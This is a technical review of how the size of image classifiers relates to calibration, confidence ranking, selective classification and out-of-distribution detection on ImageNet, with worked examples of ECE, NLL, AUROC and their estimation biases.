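# Model Scale and Uncertainty Estimation in Large-Scale Image Classification: Size, Calibration, Out-of-Distribution Detection and Ensembles

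## How a classifier's uncertainty is measured, and what counts as scale

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". It also outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the probability that the answer is right. A hospital, for instance, might accept high-confidence answers and send the remaining images to a physician. How well this works depends on how reliable the confidences are. Nearly all modern image classifiers are neural networks, which have grown enormously over the past decade. Larger networks generally make fewer mistakes, but whether they also give better confidences depends on which property of the confidences one measures and which kind of growth one means.

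Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 object classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers often add four further test sets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used all four in a survey of 180 networks. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new images, collected by closely following the original labelling protocol. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of synthetic damage, such as blur, pixelation and compression artefacts, to the original images at five severities each. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions, such as drawings, cartoons and sculptures, of 200 of the classes. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, also from 200 classes, that people recognise, chosen because they are hard for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. All four are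 examples of distribution shift, because the classes are known but the images differ from those in training.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one score for each class, the logit. A function named the softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.67. Doubling every logit raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the prediction. Two networks can therefore predict the same label for every image but with very different confidences.

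### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of all predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% are right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

This condition covers only the top class. A stricter condition requires every probability in the output to be reliable. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. A doctor would want the 10% to be reliable too. Most ImageNet studies check only the top class, because the full condition is very hard to check with 1,000 classes.

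The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The high-confidence bin holds 600 predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. The low-confidence bin holds 400, with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Over all 1,000 predictions, however, the mean confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.80, a gap of only 0.01, because overconfidence in the first bin offsets underconfidence in the second.

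A low ECE does not make confidences useful. Kumar and colleagues point out that if half the images in a data set show cats and half show dogs, a model that outputs 0.5 every time is calibrated but uninformative. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) demonstrated the same problem on ImageNet in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They estimated the accuracy of a popular vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on 10,000 images, then used that single number as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. The ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because the predicted classes were the same, but the confidences could no longer distinguish likely correct predictions from likely errors.

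Two other measures expose the trick. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability that the network gave to the correct class $y_i$ of each image:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_{i,\,y_i}$$

An image's NLL is 0.11 if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 if it gives it 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average NLL a lot. The Brier score is the squared distance between the output probabilities and the ideal answer (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), averaged over images. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, the NLL more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score rose from 0.23 to 0.28.

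Both measures are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Most classifiers are trained by minimising the NLL, which would calibrate them given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. In practice, overfitting and a poor match between network and data can leave them miscalibrated. As *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains, the expected score combines calibration error with the uncertainty about the class that remains after the network's probabilities are corrected. A more accurate network can therefore have a better NLL without being better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found NLL and Brier score so closely tied to classification error that they also compared networks after subtracting the part of each score that the error alone would predict.

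### Ranking and the option not to answer

For deciding which predictions to check, the ranking of the confidences matters more than their exact values. The standard measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the two-bin example, the AUROC would be 0.69 if every prediction had the mean confidence of its bin. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.88 across 523 ImageNet classifiers.

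A model can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to rank its correct predictions above its wrong ones, or the reverse. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

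| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 |
| NLL (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.54 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error rate on the 40% most confident predictions | 0.05 | 0 |

An investor who follows Model B only when its confidence is 0.6 never loses, whereas Model A's output gives no help in avoiding the 5% of trades that are bad. Model B's fault is also easier to fix. A record of past predictions would show that its 0.6 means "right" and its 0.4 means "wrong", so the investor could reinterpret the numbers. Model A gives every prediction the same confidence, so no adjustment to that number can separate good trades from bad ones. Galil and colleagues do not conclude that AUROC is the better measure in general. A weather forecaster who must give a probability every day cannot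 abstain, so ECE or the Brier score is the relevant test there.

Selective classification puts the investor's rule in general form. The classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on that share:

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{number of answers with confidence} \ge \tau}$$

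In the two-bin example, a threshold between the bins gives a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of 0.10, half the error rate at full coverage. A plot of risk against coverage shows the whole trade-off. Many papers reduce it to the area under the curve (AURC), which may not show whether a model can reach the accuracy a user needs. Galil and colleagues compare EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, with the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. The convolutional network has better accuracy and a better AURC, but no threshold raises its accuracy above 95%, while the transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below 0.5.

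Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace part of the trouble to the denominator. At low coverage few predictions remain, so one confident mistake produces a large selective risk, and the AURC adds up many such values. They divide the number of accepted mistakes by all images instead, and name the resulting area AUGRC; it is the average risk that an error slips through undetected. When every mistake counts the same, it depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC:

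$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

In a comparison of 13 ways of scoring confidence, changing the measure substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. On the stock-market models, the formula gives 0.025 for A and 0.18 for B, so the accurate model, A, again scores better. Favoring accuracy is reasonable for a measure of total undetected error, but it prevents the AUGRC from isolating the quality of the confidence scores.

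AUROC does isolate it, and has drawn an objection for that reason. Ding and colleagues showed in 2019 that a model's AUROC can be raised by making the model worse, if its least confident correct predictions are turned into mistakes and the confidences are left unchanged. Low confidence then goes with error more often than before. Galil and colleagues reply that a real network's confidence would be unlikely to stay fixed while its prediction changed, and that they did not see the effect among the networks they tested. They add that a model driven to an AUROC of 1 this way would let its users avoid every error, though they could rely on its predictions in only a small share of cases. A comparison between networks of different size should still report accuracy alongside AUROC, because size changes both.

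### Unfamiliar classes and two kinds of uncertainty

A network with 1,000 classes assigns every image to one of them, even if the image shows something that belongs to none. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging such images, for example because the network's confidence is low. The AUROC is also used here, as the probability that an image from a known class gets a higher score than an image from an unknown one. Calibration is of little help because every answer about an unknown class is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high. The literature uses the term "out-of-distribution" loosely. Minderer and colleagues, for instance, apply it to the benchmarks ImageNet-V2, C, R and A, although every image in them shows a known class. OOD detection should be kept separate from distribution shift because a network should classify a blurred cat correctly but give no answer for an unknown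 animal.

A classifier may be less confident about an image because its class is unfamiliar or because the image is blurred, and these are different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, through noisy labels or overlapping classes that cannot be told apart from the image alone. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of how images and classes relate, and it should shrink as training data accumulate. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, explains that someone who knew the true class probabilities for an image would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes remained possible. More images of the same sort cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but extra measurements of each object can.

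Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to measure separately. Researchers often treat total uncertainty as the sum of the two, and with an ensemble of networks they estimate the epistemic part from how much the members disagree. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the literature defines each term in several incompatible ways. *Position* (2025), which discusses uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which aleatoric estimates detected OOD images about as well as epistemic estimates did. In those experiments, epistemic estimates also predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. An estimate labelled "epistemic" is therefore a proxy, and a change in it as networks grow need not mean that their epistemic uncertainty has changed.

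### Two biases in the calibration error

Any claim that larger networks are better or worse calibrated depends on an estimate of the ECE, and that estimate has two systematic errors, one upward and one downward.

Binning lowers the measured calibration error because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel. Merging the two halves of the earlier example, for instance, would reduce the ECE from 0.05 to 0.01. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error can never exceed the true error. They also showed that for any fixed set of bins, one can construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, they recalibrated VGG16, an older convolutional network, and measured a root-mean-square version of the calibration error on 25,000 images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

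Finite samples bias the ECE upward. Even in a perfectly calibrated bin, the accuracy on a limited number of images will differ somewhat from the confidence, and taking the absolute value makes every difference positive. For 20 predictions with a true accuracy of 0.8, the average gap is about 0.07, and for 2,000 predictions it is about 0.007. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences followed the same distribution as those of a real network. They drew a million test sets of 200 predictions each and found that the ECE with 15 bins was systematically large, although the true calibration error was zero.

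More bins weaken the downward bias and strengthen the upward one, so measured ECE can rise with the number of bins either because finer bins reveal hidden miscalibration or because they add sampling noise. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, found such a rise across 117,702 small networks tested on small images, including a shrunken version of ImageNet. After temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one fitted number), ECE doubled at 100 bins and quintupled at 500. The ranking of networks at 500 bins was almost unrelated to the ranking at 100, which suggests that the rise came more from sampling noise than from hidden miscalibration.

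The upward bias in ECE depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for convolutional networks from the BiT family that differed in size, pretraining data and pretraining time. After temperature scaling, the points lay close to a straight line that sloped up with one number of bins and down with another. Depending on the number of bins, the more accurate networks could therefore appear better or worse calibrated on the same images.

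Their explanation uses the squared gap, which is easier to analyse. Let $A$ be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be its confidence. In a bin with $n$ predictions, sampling adds on average

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,C]\right)$$

to the squared gap. If $\alpha$ is the accuracy in the bin, the variance of $A$ is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The covariance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in mean confidence between the correct and the wrong predictions in the bin. The bias is therefore

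$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\delta) + \mathrm{Var}[C]\right)$$

In a narrow bin, $\delta$ and the variance of $C$ are small, so the main remaining term is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.24 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.09 at 90%. Above 50% accuracy, the ECE of the less accurate network is therefore biased upward more, and adding bins increases this bias by making $n$ smaller. With enough bins, the bias can reverse a trend in which the more accurate networks had the higher ECE.

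The effect also appears with carefully chosen bins. In their main analysis, Minderer and colleagues divided predictions on 40,000 images into 100 equal bins of 400. A perfectly calibrated bin of that size with an accuracy of 80% would still show an average gap of 0.016. Bins with accuracies near 100% would show less, but the networks' ECEs are only about 0.01 to 0.03 after temperature scaling, so small differences between model sizes are weak evidence on their own. Minderer and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the analysis with other versions of the ECE, NLL and the Brier score, and by considering calibration together with accuracy. The set of networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and calibration stayed largely the same.

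There are better estimators than the standard binned ECE. Roelofs and colleagues recommend putting equal numbers of predictions in each bin and adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. When they used this method to choose between recalibration methods for ten networks, it agreed with their best estimate of the true error seven times, while the standard ECE agreed three times. Berta and colleagues use no bins. They fit a function that corrects the network's probabilities, apply it to images held out from the fitting, and take the improvement in a suitable loss as the calibration error. An imperfect correction recovers only part of the possible improvement, so the estimate is too low on average. They also prove that no unbiased estimator is possible, even in the simplest setting. However, most of the published evidence on network size uses the binned ECE.

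### What counts as scale

"Larger" has at least five meanings in this literature, and they do not move together.

The most common measure of scale is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The BiT networks in Minderer and colleagues' survey have from 25.5 million to 936.5 million. The count orders networks sensibly within one family but not across families. AlexNet, from 2012, has 62.4 million parameters, more than twice as many as the smallest BiT network, but is far less accurate.

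Multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) measure the computation needed for one prediction. ViT-B/16 has slightly fewer parameters than ViT-B/32 (86.9 million against 88.3 million), but it needs far more MACs because it cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32, and so processes four times as many. It is also the more powerful network. The choice of unit also affects what counts as a fair comparison with an ensemble, since five members need five times the MACs of one.

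Raising image resolution increases a convolutional network's MACs but not its parameter count, because the network applies the same weights at more positions. Unlike adding weights, raising resolution may also remove some of the aleatoric uncertainty, because a sharper image can contain detail that distinguishes two similar classes. Galil and colleagues therefore relate their measures to parameter count and input size separately.

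The last two meanings of scale are the amount of training data and the length of training. Many ImageNet classifiers are first trained on a larger collection (pretraining) and then adapted to ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet itself, on the 12.8 million images of ImageNet-21K, and on the 300 million of JFT-300. Those networks also differed in how long they had trained, so the team also varied the amount of data at a fixed number of training steps, and the number of steps at a fixed amount of data. More data had little consistent effect on the calibration error. Longer pretraining lowered the classification error and slightly raised the calibration error. If both had increased together, as they usually do when a laboratory scales up, the effect of longer training would have looked like an effect of more data.

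## Model size and calibration, on familiar images and under distribution shift

The view that larger networks are worse calibrated comes largely from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper opens by comparing two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had a mean confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy.

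LeNet and the ResNet differ in many ways besides size, so Guo and colleagues also ran two narrower experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-100. One added layers while keeping 64 filters in each. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image, and a layer's width is its number of filters.) The other added filters while keeping 14 layers. ECE grew substantially with depth and with width, although the extra capacity could reduce the classification error. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

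### Why extra capacity can produce overconfidence

In the proposed mechanism, a network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower its training NLL by becoming more confident. If the first class is correct in the earlier example, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the NLL is 0.41, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.14. Doubling the logits always lowers the training NLL when the network makes no mistakes on the training set.

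Increasing the logits may not lower the NLL on new images. Suppose that 70% of test predictions are right and that the correct class has the second-highest logit in the other 30%. Doubling the logits then raises the average test NLL from 0.71 to 0.74. Accuracy stays at 70%, while mean confidence rises from 67% to 87%. A network with more capacity can reach a lower training NLL, so Guo and colleagues expect it to be more overconfident on average.

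The training curves of a 110-layer ResNet showed signs of this. Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately after the learning rate cut at epoch 250. For the rest of training, test NLL rose while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy would therefore have kept the network with the worse probabilities.

Guo and colleagues found that calibration also varied with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training. Increasing weight decay kept improving the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalisation made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. The depth and width results therefore show the effect of size under one way of training, and Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality.

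Later work on small networks partly confirms the pattern. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) used MSDNet, a single network that can stop and classify an image at any of eight exits, from shallow to deep. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 65.1% at the first exit to 74.9% at the last, and ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.139. The larger of two MSDNets was also more overconfident, particularly at the later exits.

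*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) found a less regular relation between size and calibration in a family of very small convolutional networks. ECE was 0.013 for a network with 22,000 parameters, peaked at 0.110 for one with 1.2 million, and fell again in larger ones. At the peak, mean confidence was 0.83 and accuracy was 0.72, so overconfidence accounts for nearly all of the ECE. The smallest network had a low ECE because its confidence was low on nearly all images. It was right on 42% of them, and even its correct predictions had a mean confidence of only 0.57. In a second architecture, ECE jumped at the largest size although accuracy barely changed.

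Results on small images may not carry over to ImageNet. Tao and colleagues ranked 6,466 small architectures by ECE and found no correlation between the rankings on CIFAR-10 (similar small photographs in ten classes) and on a shrunken ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate architectures, the correlation was negative. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the shrunken ImageNet agreed better, which gives some support to Guo and colleagues' choice of data, but the size effect still has to be checked on ImageNet itself.

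### Larger members of one family on ImageNet

Minderer and colleagues compared model size and calibration across 180 networks from 16 families. Within most families, the larger networks had a somewhat higher expected calibration error (ECE) and a clearly lower classification error. The trend in ECE appeared only after temperature scaling, because differences in average over- or underconfidence hid it in the raw confidences.

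Larger models lost little calibration compared with the accuracy they gained. The larger of two ViT vision transformers had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller. In the convolutional BiT family, the largest network (R152x4) had an error eight percentage points lower than the smallest (R50x1) and an ECE 0.009 higher.

A larger network often comes with more pretraining data, but more data had little consistent effect on the ECE of BiT networks, as mentioned earlier. Two of these networks exist in versions pretrained on the same three collections, which allows a comparison of size at equal amounts of data. Their ECEs on ImageNet, after temperature scaling, were:

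| Pretraining images | R50x1 (25.5 million parameters) | R101x3 (387.9 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

With each collection, the larger network had the higher ECE, by 0.005 to 0.013. Sampling noise inflates ECE more for less accurate networks, so it would tend to shrink this gap. The comparison is good evidence that size has a small effect in this family, but it cannot separate depth from width, because R101x3 has about twice as many layers as R50x1 and is three times as wide.

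One convolutional family, ResNeXt-WSL, showed the opposite trend. Its four models, pretrained on billions of social-media images with hashtags as labels, range from 88 million to 829 million parameters, and both accuracy and calibration improved with size. Minderer and colleagues left the reason to future research.

Size alone did not explain the differences between families. At any given accuracy, ViT networks were better calibrated than BiT networks, and changing a BiT network's size did not close the gap. MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of transformers, was also among the best calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspected that convolution's built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels play a part. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) compared one ViT with one ResNet using a calibration measure that doesn't require bins. The ViT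 had the lower error at all eleven brightness levels tested, but on a second measure in the same paper, the better network varied with brightness.

Should a user then prefer the larger, slightly worse calibrated network? Minderer and colleagues compared the costs in selective classification, where a wrong answer costs $c_w$ and an abstention costs $c_a$. With coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $r(\phi)$, the cost per image is

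$$\text{cost} = c_w\,\phi\,r(\phi) + c_a\,(1-\phi)$$

R152x4 had a lower cost than R50x1 at every cost ratio they tried, as long as the classifier abstained on no more than 70% of images. The larger ViT had a lower cost than the smaller one at every abstention rate tested. For this scenario, they recommended using the most accurate network available, regardless of differences in ECE.

The comparison is a weak test of calibration. If two networks abstain equally often, their abstention costs are equal, so the network with the lower selective risk has the lower total cost. Selective risk depends on accuracy and on the order of the confidences. Raising every confidence without changing the order would ruin the calibration but leave the total cost unchanged. Miscalibration does matter when a user takes the confidences at face value, for example by accepting every prediction above 0.95 in the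 belief that at most one in 20 will be wrong.

### Families in which calibration improves with size

Galil and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between parameter count and ECE across 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public repositories. Within single model families the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some and negative in others.

They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the networks come in the same order by size as by quality, and −1 if the orders are opposite. In the selection below, a positive number means larger networks did better. The ECE of the raw confidences measures calibration, and the AUROC measures ranking.

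| Family | Networks | Size and calibration | Size and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetX | 12 | −0.96 | 0.20 |
| DLA | 10 | −0.90 | 0.77 |
| BiT | 8 | −0.85 | −0.20 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9 | −0.80 | 0.90 |
| ViT | 31 | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| ResNeXt, hashtag pretraining | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| XCiT | 28 | 0.94 | −0.79 |

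Larger networks in DLA, a convolutional family, were worse calibrated but better at ranking, while larger networks in XCiT, a transformer family, were better calibrated but worse at ranking. Of the 43 families that Galil and colleagues list, larger networks tended to have lower ECE in 26 and higher ECE in 17. Ranking improved with size in 13 of those 17. A larger network from one of these 13 families may need its confidences corrected, but its errors are easier to pick out.

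These results conflict less with those of Minderer and colleagues than the overall findings make it seem. In both surveys, calibration worsened with size for BiT and ViT and improved for ResNeXt with hashtag pretraining. Galil and colleagues also covered many more families and used raw confidences, so each family's average overconfidence or underconfidence affected the correlation.

The correlations also have limits. A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the networks, so −0.90 could correspond to a rise in ECE of 0.005 or of 0.1. Several families have only four to six members. Input resolution can also vary with parameter count. Among EfficientNets, calibration had a correlation of −0.38 with input resolution, slightly stronger than its correlation with parameter count.

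OpenAI's CLIP networks learned to match images with captions from the web. In zero-shot use, they classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet. Larger zero-shot CLIP networks were much better at ranking but worse calibrated. With an added final layer trained on ImageNet, size and calibration were almost uncorrelated (0.1 across eight networks). The best calibrated of these eight, built on the mid-sized ViT-B/32, had an ECE of 0.013, lower than that of 96% of the networks in the survey.

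Galil and colleagues attribute the sign of the correlation between size and calibration to the architecture, but in their results training seems to matter at least as much. Their list includes four architectures both with and without distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. With distillation, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.02 for XCiT, from 0.97 to 0.20 for ResMLP, and from 0.41 to −0.77 for one group of ViTs. For PiT, another transformer, it fell from 1.00 to −1.00, though with only four networks of each kind.

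Guo and colleagues' mechanism could explain why ECE rises with model size in some families and falls in others. Suppose that extra capacity raises confidence by 0.03 more than it raises accuracy. ECE would then rise to 0.08 in a family that starts out overconfident by 0.05, and fall to 0.02 in one that starts out underconfident by 0.05. Testing this would require knowing whether each network is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE doesn't show because it takes absolute values.

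### How training makes a network overconfident or underconfident

The clearest case of underconfidence from training is label smoothing. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$q_{\text{correct}} = 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad q_{\text{other}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

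With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target for the correct class is about 0.90, and a network minimises its loss by matching that value. Raising its confidence to 0.99 would increase its loss on the image from 1.01 to 1.16. Guo and colleagues' explanation depends on the loss continuing to fall as confidence rises, which label smoothing prevents. Label smoothing also trains the network to give a confidence of about 0.90 on images that it almost never gets wrong.

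In the survey by Minderer and colleagues, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family trained with label smoothing and the only one that was strongly underconfident. To test whether smoothing was the cause, they trained EfficientNet-B4 with several amounts of it. Smoothing lowered the network's confidence and had a similar effect on ResNets. They concluded that smoothing lowers confidence without improving calibration in general.

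Mixup and CutMix also train networks on targets below 1. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so an image made of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. Newer training recipes often combine several such methods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

In Galil and colleagues' survey, ViTs trained with three of seven recipes beat every other kind of network on ranking and calibration, but ViTs trained with the other four did not. Label smoothing cannot explain the difference, because all three successful recipes and three of the other four used it. Galil and colleagues also dismissed pretraining, the optimiser and advanced augmentation as explanations. That left batch size, which was 4,096 images in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the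 others, but they noted that a factor of two seems too little to explain so large a gap. In their list of settings, the three successful recipes also all used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and not CutMix, while the other four used CutMix and not dropout. Seven recipes are too few to separate the effects of batch size, dropout and CutMix.

Size does not explain the success of these ViTs either. The best-calibrated one was ViT-T/16, a "tiny" version, with an ECE of 0.0054.

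Galil and colleagues' evidence on distillation was firmer because they compared pairs of networks that differed only in the method being tested. Distillation improved both ECE and AUROC more than adversarial training, pretraining on ImageNet-21K, or training with weak or partial labels. It seemed to help greatly even when the teacher was much worse on both measures. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K alone improved ECE only slightly and lowered AUROC.

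The effect of distillation can also be mistaken for an effect of size. In one group of networks, researchers pruned a large network, removing part of it, and then trained the smaller network with the original as its teacher. The smaller students outperformed their teachers, though apparently on only one of the two measures. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement. Comparing only the large originals with these students could therefore suggest that smaller networks give better confidence estimates, when the improvement came from distillation.

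By 2025, underconfidence had appeared in several widely used networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with ideas borrowed from transformers, and the transformers BEiT and EVA. The older ones were ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT and Swin. All three newer networks were underconfident and had higher ECEs than the older ones, despite being more accurate. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT.

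This result resembles the old rule that better networks are worse calibrated, except that the error is underconfidence, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues described. It also does not show an effect of size, because ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and Swin were all tested in their "base" versions, and EVA, one of the underconfident networks, in its "small" version. The networks differ in architecture, pretraining data, pretraining task and augmentation. BEiT and EVA, for instance, were first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, while ResNet-50 and Swin had no pretraining beyond ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause, which would require a series of large training runs that change one factor at a time.

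### Why distribution shift raises some calibration errors and lowers others

Distribution shift usually reduces accuracy more than it reduces confidence. The effect on ECE therefore depends on whether the network was overconfident or underconfident before the shift. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so such a shift increases ECE. For a network that was underconfident at every level, ECE is accuracy minus mean confidence, and the shift reduces it until the two are equal.

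The figures for ConvNeXt and ViT can illustrate this. If ConvNeXt were underconfident throughout, its mean confidence on ImageNet would be about 0.77, below its accuracy of 0.86. If ViT were overconfident throughout, its mean confidence would be about 0.86, above its accuracy of 0.82. If a new set of images then lowered both models' accuracy by 0.10 and their confidence by 0.07, ConvNeXt's ECE would fall from 0.094 to 0.064, while ViT's would rise from 0.038 to 0.068.

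Hekler and colleagues measured changes of about this size on ImageNet-V2, the set of newly collected photographs, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the three newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the three older ones. The newer networks' ECE also fell as the synthetic damage in ImageNet-C became more severe, even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the set of especially hard images, ECE rose greatly in the older networks and stayed fairly stable in the newer ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift.

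On this evidence, Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt, with a correction for familiar images, where reliable confidences matter. Minderer and colleagues saw the same behaviour in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent in 2021 but judged it less favourably. They argued that an underconfident network is merely tuned to a certain amount of shift and is worse calibrated when the shift is weaker. That objection applies to the falling ECE in the 2025 results, but Hekler and colleagues also found that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones. Starting out underconfident would not by itself produce that difference, so the newer networks do seem to be more robust.

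### Size under distribution shift

The survey by Minderer and colleagues is again the main evidence on how size affects calibration under shift. Larger networks tended to have higher ECE on undamaged ImageNet images, but in most families they became better calibrated than smaller ones as the damage in ImageNet-C grew more severe. This reversal was clearest after temperature scaling had removed each network's average over- or underconfidence on ordinary images, so initial underconfidence cannot explain it.

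Part of the reason may be accuracy. In the three best families, both classification error and ECE tended to rise more slowly in the larger networks as the damage increased. A network that loses less accuracy needs to lower its confidence less to remain calibrated. Across levels of damage and network sizes, ECE and classification error were so closely related that a power law of the form $\mathrm{ECE} = a \times \text{error}^k$ fitted some families well. Some correlation is expected because random noise in a network's outputs increases both. But the curves differed between families, so networks from different families could have the same error rate and different ECEs.

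ECE also changed much less than classification error. For the most robust families, MLP-Mixer and ViT, Minderer and colleagues judged that the loss of accuracy under shift would probably matter more in practice than the loss of calibration.

A later study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), found no such benefit of size. Among networks without pretraining, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. The study also compared two ViT-B networks of the same size, one trained from scratch and the other starting from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels. The second was better calibrated, which the study attributes to pretraining.

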